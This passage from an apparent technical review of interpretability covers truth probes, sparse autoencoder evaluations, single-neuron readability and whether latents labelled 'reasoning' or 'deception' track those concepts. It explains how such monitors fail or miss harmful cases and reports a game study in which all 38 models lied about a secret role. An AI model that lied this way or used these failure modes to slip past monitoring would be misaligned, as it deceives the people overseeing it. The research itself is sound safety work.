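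The probes trained on labels from the easy task failed in the same way as the unsupervised methods. That task compares numbers, which involves no political stance, so nothing in the training discouraged the probes from relying on stance. Labels can therefore fail to protect against a dominant feature if that feature is absent from the labelled data.

### Combining many directions

The right direction may still be among the next hundred if the most salient one is wrong. Canavan and colleagues therefore tried ensembles that add up the scores from the first 128 or 256 principal components, or from as many random directions.

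They weighted the directions in two ways. *Consensus weighting*, which uses no labels, adds the directions one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. The second method gives more weight to directions that do well on the easy labelled task. Under their formula, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task counts about 55 times as much as one with 0.5. They also trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

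On LIAR, only the ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more than stance when correctness was the requested feature. On Civil Comments, only the repeated-prompting method followed the requested feature more than the competing one. No method was reliable on both datasets. Scaling all directions to the same variance, to keep the strongest from dominating the sum, made the ensembles worse on the problems with the professor.

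Consensus weighting can fail when many of the directions partly follow a strong competing feature, because the majority will then follow it too. The easy labels can correct this only if the directions that work on simple comparisons also work on the hard task.

### Rare cases and questions without answers

Safety monitoring usually involves looking for a few bad cases among many harmless ones, which is a problem for normalisation. Suppose the difference within a pair is +1 along the truth direction for a correct claim and −1 for an incorrect one. If 99% of the claims are correct, the average is 0.98, and subtracting it leaves 0.02 for the correct claims and −1.98 for the incorrect ones. The variance along the truth direction falls from 1 to about 0.04, and it would fall to 0 if all the claims were correct.

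On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA got much worse, as expected, when the training set contained only correct solutions. But when it contained only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with a balanced set or better. This surprised Canavan and colleagues, because the same argument applies to incorrect solutions. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how strongly the model represents them as wrong. The difference would then not always be exactly −1, and some variance would remain after the subtraction.

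A second test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the sequences in the training set were safe, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on comparisons between numbers, without any command sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

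Even these scores may overstate how well the methods work. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could gain accuracy by detecting the weaker model's style.

The last test mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no correct answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method should give extreme scores to the mathematical claims and middling scores to the political ones. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

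relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

G is the set of mathematics scores, and X is an equal mixture of the mathematics and politics scores. The value approaches 1 if the politics scores all lie close to the average mathematics score, and it is 0.5 if both sets have the same distribution. If each set has a variance of 1 and their averages differ by 2, the mixture has a variance of 2 and the value is 0.25.

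Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-label methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. The repeated-prompting method performed well on the mathematical texts, but its confidence was just as high on the political ones. CCS mainly separated the mathematical texts from the political ones. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such a large difference between the two sources is unrealistic and made this outcome more likely.

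## Tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial data and against random controls

An experiment with a planted cue tests one competing feature, and the other features in the activations remain unknown. To check a whole dictionary, researchers can generate artificial activations from features they have chosen and compare every latent with every true feature. Real activations have no known list of true features, so researchers can instead replace part of the SAE, or the network it describes, with random numbers and measure how far the scores fall.

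### Three thousand known features in a hundred dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation is the sum

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if off, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. The features switch on independently, with about 20 on at a time.

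They trained four types of SAE on these activations. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, the same numbers as for the true features.

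When every feature was equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. These three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance.

An SAE can reconstruct activations this well without the true features because it has so many directions in so small a space that some partly align with any activation. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so a single latent can remove about 12% of the activation's squared length. If we chose 20 latents one after another and each removed 12% of what remained, together they would remove about 93%. An SAE chooses its latents in one pass and removes less than that, but reaching 67% does not prove that it has found the features.

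Features in real networks differ widely in frequency, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version with frequencies from about three in a million to about six in a hundred. All four types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This fits the earlier calculation that a latent's gain is proportional to its feature's frequency. In this version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is on. Matryoshka recovered slightly more moderately frequent features than the other types, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

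Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since real features are correlated. But their artificial data are probably harder than real activations in one respect. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude. With 20 features on at strength 1, the projection onto a feature that is off therefore varies around zero by about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 features that are off will have projections above 1, the true strength of the features that are on.

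Suppose instead that Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features in its 2,304 dimensions, with 160 on at a time. The same calculation gives a variation of 0.26, and only about five of the features that are off would have readings above 1. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an SAE that fails on the artificial data could do better on a network with less interference. However, interference does not fully explain why the three types failed, because TopK found nearly every direction when the frequencies were equal.

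### Correlated features, absorption and the sparsity setting

*SynthSAEBench*, the artificial-data benchmark, adds correlations between features. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four types of SAE on it, once with 20 active latents and once with 100. The table gives the explained variance and the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE type | Explained variance, 20 active | Average cosine, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Average cosine, 100 active |
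|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 explain nearly the same share of the variance, 0.897 and 0.891, but their average cosines are 0.644 and 0.489. So two SAEs can reconstruct about equally well and still differ substantially in recovery. The experiment used the hyperparameters from the earlier artificial data, and some of these SAEs might do better with settings chosen for the benchmark.

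Correlations cause particular trouble when one feature implies another. Korznikov and colleagues list this problem, *feature absorption*, among the known faults of SAEs. The usual example is the first letter of a word. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along a direction u and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction v. The activation for "short" is then u + v, while the activations for other words that start with S contain u without v. An SAE could have one latent for u and one for v, both active on "short". But if the second latent lies along u + v instead, it can reconstruct "short" without the first. As with features that always occur together, using one latent instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, or lets another latent be active if the SAE limits their number.

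The "starts with S" latent now has to stay inactive on "short". The encoder can easily do this by taking the dot product with u − v, which gives 1 for u and 0 for u + v. The latent then responds to words that start with S, except "short" and perhaps several other common words that have their own latents. A person who reads its most active inputs will see only words that start with S and will have no reason to suspect that some are missing.

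Absorption could also affect a safety-relevant concept. If requests to forge prescriptions are common enough to get their own latent, that latent may absorb the part of the activation that represents harmful intent. A latent that seems to detect harmful requests in general would then fail to activate on requests to forge prescriptions, and a monitor that relied on it would miss them all. Unlike the merging of two features that always occur together, absorption can happen even when the data contain many examples of the general feature without the specific one.

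The number of latents an SAE can use at once also affects which directions it learns. Suppose that list format and harmful intent lie along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and that harmless lists, harmful prose and harmful lists are equally common. An SAE with two latents can use the two true directions and make no error if both latents can be active at once. If only one can be active, the true directions leave a squared error of 1 on every harmful list.

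Turning the list latent about 32 degrees towards harmful intent reduces the total error over the three cases from 1 to 0.38, because the latent then fits harmful lists much better and harmless ones only slightly worse. Turning the harm latent towards list format would work equally well. The best dictionary under this limit therefore contains a latent that mixes the two features, even though each feature also appears alone in the data. Too loose a limit creates the opposite problem. In Delisle and Tan's work, discussed earlier, an SAE with spare latents could replace one direction with any of infinitely many pairs.

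On artificial data, researchers can set the limit to the true number of active features. They do not know this number for a real network, and it probably varies between activations. Korznikov and colleagues tried limits from 80 to 320 on real activations.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three *frozen* versions, in which training cannot freely change some of the random starting values:

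- *Frozen decoder*: each latent keeps a random direction. Training adjusts only when the latent is active and how strongly.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each latent's direction can move, but its cosine with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- *Frozen encoder*: each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Training adjusts the threshold for responding and the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

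An SAE that has learned the network's features should do much better than any of these. The comparison uses three common measures besides explained variance.

The *automated interpretability score* measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. The language model GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the text sequences that most activated a latent and wrote a description. A separate copy then received the description and 100 new sequences, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5. Each SAE's result is an average over 200 random latents.

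*Sparse probing* measures how well a single latent predicts whether a known concept is present. For each concept, the procedure uses labelled examples to select the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on that latent alone. The score is again accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5. A second version uses the best five latents.

*Causal editing* measures whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. The RAVEL test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latent strengths at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

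These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents and averages over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
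| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary reports that frozen SAEs match fully trained ones on interpretability, editing and single-latent probing, but it combines results from different frozen versions. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 or 0.88 on interpretability (the paper's abstract and text differ), against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing result, 0.69 against 0.72, comes from the frozen decoder. No single version comes close to the trained SAE on every measure, and the two fully frozen versions fall well behind on explained variance and editing.

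The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within its permitted range is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, so a soft-frozen latent will practically never match a feature exactly. It can still come fairly close. A latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r and spend the rest of its length on a feature f at right angles to r:

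d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

This latent has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, while the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a good deal about the network's features, so its high scores are less surprising than they would be if its directions were truly random.

Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A latent can respond to sentences about deadlines while adding a nearly random direction to the reconstruction. The random directions influence what the encoder learns without fully determining it. Only the frozen encoder tests responses that come from random projections, and in that test only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. That any did is still notable, since those projections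 weren't trained to pick out a concept.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail to change the target fact but leave every other fact alone. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is only a quarter as far above 0.5 as the trained SAE's score. On the other two sets of activations, from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could barely distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart.

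Single-latent probing is better evidence for the paper's argument. At layer 12, a trained SAE's best latent was only slightly more accurate than the best latent with a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. When a probe could use five latents instead of one, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.05 for the frozen decoder and from 0.06 to 0.13 for the soft-frozen one. The gap was also larger at layer 19, where a trained JumpReLU SAE reached 0.813 with one latent and the best frozen version reached 0.736.

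Across all the layers, models and frozen versions, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the results as a whole. But a score such as 0.70 on probing or 0.88 on interpretability is not enough to show that an SAE has learned the network's features, because SAEs with large random components reach such scores too.

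The concepts in the probing test were professions, product categories, sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Most of these are surface features that shift activations a lot, so even a direction that only roughly matches one can detect it. A concept that shifts activations less might separate trained from frozen SAEs more clearly, or neither might detect it.

For both trained and frozen SAEs, a description can be too broad and still get a high interpretability score, because the negative examples are random sequences. If a latent responds only to French questions but is described as "French text", the judge will still classify nearly all the random sequences correctly, since very few of them are in French. The decoy test for clusters has the same limitation because its decoys came from unrelated clusters.

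Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs may achieve most of their performance without moving far from their random starting directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions had barely moved. After 10% of training, the cosines with the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. This SAE reconstructed activations well early in training, but its directions could have moved much further in the remaining 90%.

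Raising the minimum cosine between each latent in the soft-frozen decoder and its random starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but the single-latent probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. A latent held to 0.95 can reach a cosine of at most about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting direction, so this version is a fairer random control than the original, and it still does reasonably well.

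TopK was the only type of SAE that recovered most of the features in any of the artificial tests, but it showed no special advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data. The test on real activations cannot confirm this, because the true features are unknown and the test's metrics did not distinguish trained SAEs from frozen ones. TopK might therefore recover more features than the other types without scoring any better.

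### Random networks and repeated runs

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. This can happen because a random transformer still gives every token its own starting vector, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. Each layer then adds an update without erasing what was there. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "in", and a language model can describe it correctly. That description will predict almost perfectly where the latent activates in new examples.

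Text also has structure of its own, since words differ in frequency and occur in recognisable combinations, and a random network can pass on much of that structure. Plate's warning that Elman's clusters might appear in an untrained network was an early version of this point. Average scores over a whole dictionary are therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned. Some latents in a trained network still clearly depend on learned computation rather than just reflecting the input. A researcher could identify them by comparing the trained and random networks latent by latent and setting aside those that both produce. A random network should still produce a latent for a particular alarming word, but not one for harmful intent expressed in many different words.

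Researchers can also train the same SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random starting values. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such runs learn different features. The earlier results from Delisle and Tan show that the amount of agreement between runs depends on the model and the loss, and that a small change to the penalty or the activations can greatly alter it.

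Two runs that disagree can't both be complete and correct lists of the network's features, but both may be correct partial lists. Suppose a network has a million features that are equally useful for reconstruction, and each run learns a random 70,000 of them. Only about 7% of one run's latents would have a match in the other, even though every latent was a true feature. If the network had 100,000 features instead, about 70% would match. Low agreement therefore has at least two possible explanations. The dictionary may be too small, or many decompositions may fit the data equally well. A larger dictionary would help only in the first case.

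Disagreement between runs is a practical problem for discovery in either case. If a safety team read through one dictionary and found no latent for a hidden objective, it could not conclude that the network had no such objective, because a dictionary from another run might have contained that latent.

### Features that persist across dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new design, on the same data, and comparing their scores on each metric separately. If the new design clearly beat the frozen versions, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

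Peng and colleagues offer a more positive account. They assume that a language model's representations are sums of *atomic features*, with at most K of them active on any input, and that the features' directions are separated well enough for the activation to determine which features are active. They then ask what SAEs should find under these assumptions.

Under their first theorem, these features are essentially the only efficient way to describe the activations if inputs vary enough within every combination of K features. No other dictionary of the same size can reproduce the activations exactly with at most K entries per input, and no dictionary of any size can do so with a limit below K. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2K entries on some inputs. This result is broader than Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness result, described earlier, because the competing dictionary can differ in size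 and in its limit on active entries.

A single dictionary entry for "harmful list" saves space if harmful lists are common. But to describe a harmless list, the dictionary would need another entry that removes the harmfulness. It would then have as many entries as a dictionary with separate entries for "list" and "harmful", and its description of harmless lists would be longer. Peng and colleagues make this argument with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and considers inventing a single word for the pair.

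A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. With a suitable sparsity limit, such a dictionary should recover the most common features in its training data, and a larger one should also recover some rarer ones. This *recovery principle* explains why SAEs of different sizes or trained on different data find different features even if the network has a single true set of features. It requires that each feature in any pair sometimes appear without the other. A further theorem extends the principle to hierarchies, in which a specific feature never appears without a more general one.

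Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. If features persist as dictionaries grow, those in a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones. About 70% of the features recovered by SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of data should also share features. Between pairs of SAEs trained on five different data sets, 26% to 59% of features matched. PCA components mostly did not match at all, and their match rate never exceeded 15%.

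The result on hierarchies is relevant to absorption, where a general feature that a small SAE recovers often seems to disappear from a larger one as more specific latents take over its examples. According to the theory, the general feature should return when the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues examined three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and species) and found that recovery at every level was highest with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of the general feature fell and then rose again as the dictionary grew. If this holds more widely, the missing "short" in the earlier example is a problem of dictionary size and sparsity, not a permanent fault.

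In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, three types of SAE with the right size and sparsity found almost none of the features when all were equally frequent. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, which assumes that directions remain well separated when many are active and that training gets within a constant factor of the best possible loss. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and 20 active at a time, the directions are unlikely to be separated by a useful margin, and training may not get close enough to the best loss. Both papers find or predict that SAEs recover common features first.

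The recovery principle is therefore a mixed result for safety. Features that persist across sizes and data sets are less likely to be accidents of one training run, but the principle predicts that they will be the most prevalent, and these are often surface features. A rare safety-relevant concept would be recovered late and would seldom persist. Persistence also can't show that a feature reflects something the network has learned, since a latent for a frequent word would probably persist across SAEs trained on a random transformer.

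### Whether single neurons are already readable

Much of the appeal of SAEs comes from the superposition hypothesis, particularly the observation that single neurons respond to unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that observation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish it through earlier work on image models and at OpenAI.

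The essay is about *neurons*, the individual numbers inside a layer, whereas most of the SAEs above were trained on the running sum of updates. An MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so a single neuron can have a meaning, while a single number in the running sum usually cannot.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but he now thinks it detects the V shape they share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's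 face or a snail's shell. These cases are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the original cats and cars, because the explanation has to predict them correctly.

In the general pattern, which he calls *recursive generalisation*, a neuron starts with one concept and extends to related ones. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay at length, gives his example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". These concepts share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, whereas under superposition a network puts unrelated concepts in one neuron because they rarely occur together.

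The figures for language models are preliminary. A neuron can be pushed in two directions, each called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% of neurons he could interpret in 2023.

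A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance is not the main concern. The two GPT-2 XL figures come from different tools and different standards for a good explanation, and thezvi warns against reading the essay as showing a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures of meanings.

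Nanda's objection raises the same difficulty as the automated interpretability scores. One quoted neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. With descriptions this flexible, a determined reader may find one theme in almost any set of examples. A control similar to the frozen SAEs would be to mix the top examples of two random neurons and ask the same readers, human or machine, whether the mixture has one main job. If they often said yes, the 90% figure would reflect the readers' tendency to find themes more than the neurons' behavior.

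Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and use them directly to trace how a model computes its output. This removes one reason for preferring SAE latents, although a sparse feature does not necessarily have a single meaning. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features does not establish that superposition is present.

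If Cammarata is right, a network already has its own dictionary, so nobody has to train one or choose its sparsity. That would avoid disagreement between training runs of an SAE, but it would not make safety-relevant concepts easy to find. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that knowing part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might also contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with another neuron, and reading each neuron separately would miss this.

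Cammarata doubts that researchers should look for a single entry for deception. In the passages quoted by thezvi, he calls "deception" a useful starting point but expects deceptive behaviour to depend on smaller building blocks. He thinks researchers will understand the structure of those blocks only by mapping much more of the network. On that view, researchers could describe every entry in a dictionary correctly and still find none that means "the model is lying". He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has not yet published the technical paper behind the audits.

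## Tests of whether a latent tracks a concept or its wording

Despite doubts such as Cammarata's, many researchers still look for single latents that represent high-level concepts such as reasoning or deception. They usually take texts labeled as having or lacking the concept, pick the latents whose activations differ most between the two sets, and name each one after the concept. This can go wrong because the two sets of texts also differ in other ways.

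### How a word detector gets the name "reasoning"

Ma and colleagues, whose theorem on stable cues appeared earlier, examine this procedure for step-by-step reasoning. They take each latent's highest activation in each text and compute *Cohen's d*:

d = (mean for reasoning texts − mean for other texts) / s

Here, s is the typical standard deviation within a set. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

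Suppose 60% of reasoning excerpts and 2% of other excerpts contain "wait", the cue word from the earlier analysis, and a latent activates at 1 on "wait" and 0 on everything else. The latent then has a d of 1.6 and an AUROC of 0.79. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, the top 100 latents had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, so this one would rank near the top. Most of its top examples would be passages of careful reasoning, and a reader might well call it "reasoning" or "self-correction".

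*Steering*, or adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes, might not expose the mistake. Strengthening this latent would make the model write "wait" more often, which might lead it to check its work and score better, even though the latent represents only a word.

Reading more examples may not show what a latent tracks if they all come from one collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this for single neurons in BERT. They used about 625,000 sentences from four collections and read the ten sentences in each that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, each collection suggested a clear but different meaning. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described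 characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators also looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons and in 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But both found one in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections. SAE latents may be less prone to the problem because they are inactive on most inputs, but people name them from the same kind of evidence.

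### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues accept a latent as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- *Specificity*: it is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- *No spurious correlation*: phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider" do not activate it in text without reasoning.
- *Semantic invariance*: it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

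A contrast between two sets of texts tests only specificity. The tests of the other criteria used 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning texts or ranking method. The reasoning texts came from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, or from General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. The comparison texts came from a general web collection. All excerpts were 64 tokens long, and most configurations had 100 candidate latents, usually ranked by d.

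For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into 500 non-reasoning excerpts. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or adding a short phrase, and kept the one with the largest effect. The table gives the percentage of candidates with at least a small effect (d ≥ 0.2) and with a large one (d ≥ 0.8).

| Model and layer | s1K, any effect | s1K, large | General Inquiry, any effect | General Inquiry, large |
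|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 79 | 54 | 83 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 45 | 23 | 56 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 75 | 38 | 64 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 90 | 58 | 79 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 90 | 63 | 78 | 47 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 89 | 66 | 72 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 77 | 46 | 59 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 83 | 37 | 67 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 21 | 46 | 8 | 43 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | 56 | 2 | 43 | 1 |

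According to the paper's abstract, 45% to 90% of candidates became active after the insertion. That range covers the first seven rows and includes small effects. The small effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors with 500 excerpts on each side. But a latent with a small effect has not really become active. If activations were normally distributed, an altered excerpt would activate the latent more strongly than an unaltered one only 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, compared with 71% at 0.8.

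Comparing the insertion with the original contrast is more informative. For Gemma-3-4B at layer 17, the average d was 0.91 for the s1K reasoning texts and 1.40 for the inserted tokens, so a few words moved these latents more than actual reasoning did. The values were 0.84 and 0.54 for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, and 0.71 and 0.29 for Gemma-2-9B. The evidence that the latents detect words is therefore strong in the smaller Gemma 3 model but much weaker in the Gemma 2 models.

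These comparisons are with unaltered excerpts. Inserting unrelated words would be a useful control, particularly because activations near the start of a text can be unusual whatever the words are, and putting tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of latents in one configuration.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A latent that does not respond to a few inserted words may still depend on a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the top tokens and excerpts for up to 20 of the remaining latents in each configuration. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what pattern each latent detected. For each latent, it then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the latent's top reasoning excerpts that avoided the pattern.

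A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent to more than half the latent's highest value on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent stayed below a twentieth of that value. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three false positives and three false negatives.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for the 126 latents in the other configurations. One latent's top excerpts included a two-step calculation of 63 × 400. Gemini's tentative explanation was that this latent detected language about handling parts one at a time. Consistent with that explanation, the latent was active on "I need to wrap the plates separately".

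A long enough search will find errors in almost any detector. If a latent wrongly responded to 10% of the texts written to mislead it, 50 attempts would produce at least three false positives 89% of the time. But most searches were much shorter. In an appendix that covers 153 latents, 75% of the searches finished within two rounds. With a 10% error rate, ten attempts would produce three false positives only 7% of the time, so most of these latents must have had much higher error rates.

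The counterexamples themselves are a bigger concern. In one excerpt, the writer works out how to answer a question about AI research, but the "paraphrase" states only that generative AI is advancing quickly, so a latent for reasoning should be inactive on it. Some of the supposed non-reasoning texts contain planning, such as deciding how to pack a box, which many people would call reasoning. Independent readers could check each text for reasoning, and running the procedure on a latent with a well-established meaning would show whether any latent can pass.

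As a further check, the researchers steered Gemma-3-12B with three of the candidate latents, each at twice its highest activation on reasoning text. On a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20% with one latent and to 10% with another, and did not change with the third. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three latents.

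The abstract calls these changes minimal, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering probably stopped the model from giving usable answers. Strong steering along any of many directions could do that, so the result provides little evidence about what the latents represent.

### Whether the criteria are too strict

The criteria require a single latent to represent reasoning as a whole. But reasoning might be spread over many latents, like harmful intent in the earlier example, with separate latents for substituting values, dividing a problem into cases and noticing mistakes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule this out. The 64-token excerpts are also too short to show a model returning to an assumption it made a page earlier.

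Requiring that a latent not respond to cues such as "wait" may also be too strict. "Wait" is evidence that a text contains reasoning, so a network that estimates whether its input contains reasoning should respond to the word somewhat. The test should be whether the latent's activation also depends on the rest of the text.

However, the candidates also changed with the data. For each Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for s1K were also in the top 100 for General Inquiry. A latent for reasoning in general should appear in both lists. The criteria also suit the claim they test, that one particular latent represents reasoning. Monitoring a safety-relevant concept through a single latent relies on the same kind of claim.

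### Latents labelled "deception"

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents labeled as related to deception are active when a model lies. In its game, the model secretly leads a minority team and wins if the other players elect it president. After several scripted rounds, the model is asked which team it is on. Lying breaks the rules, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once.

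A search of a public collection of SAEs for a Gemma 2 model found latents whose machine-written labels mentioned deception, manipulation or falsehoods. Most of these latents, including one labelled "deception and betrayal", were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

This result is mainly evidence against the labels. A latent that tracks the topic of deception might be inactive when a model lies, but it should be active on the game's rules, which discuss deception and lying at length. If these latents were inactive on the rules too, they detect even the topic poorly. The same dictionary might still contain a latent that tracks lying, which a search of the labels would miss if its label did not mention deception. The secrecy latent is hard to interpret without honest replies for comparison, because a game about hidden roles involves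 secrecy whether or not the model lies.

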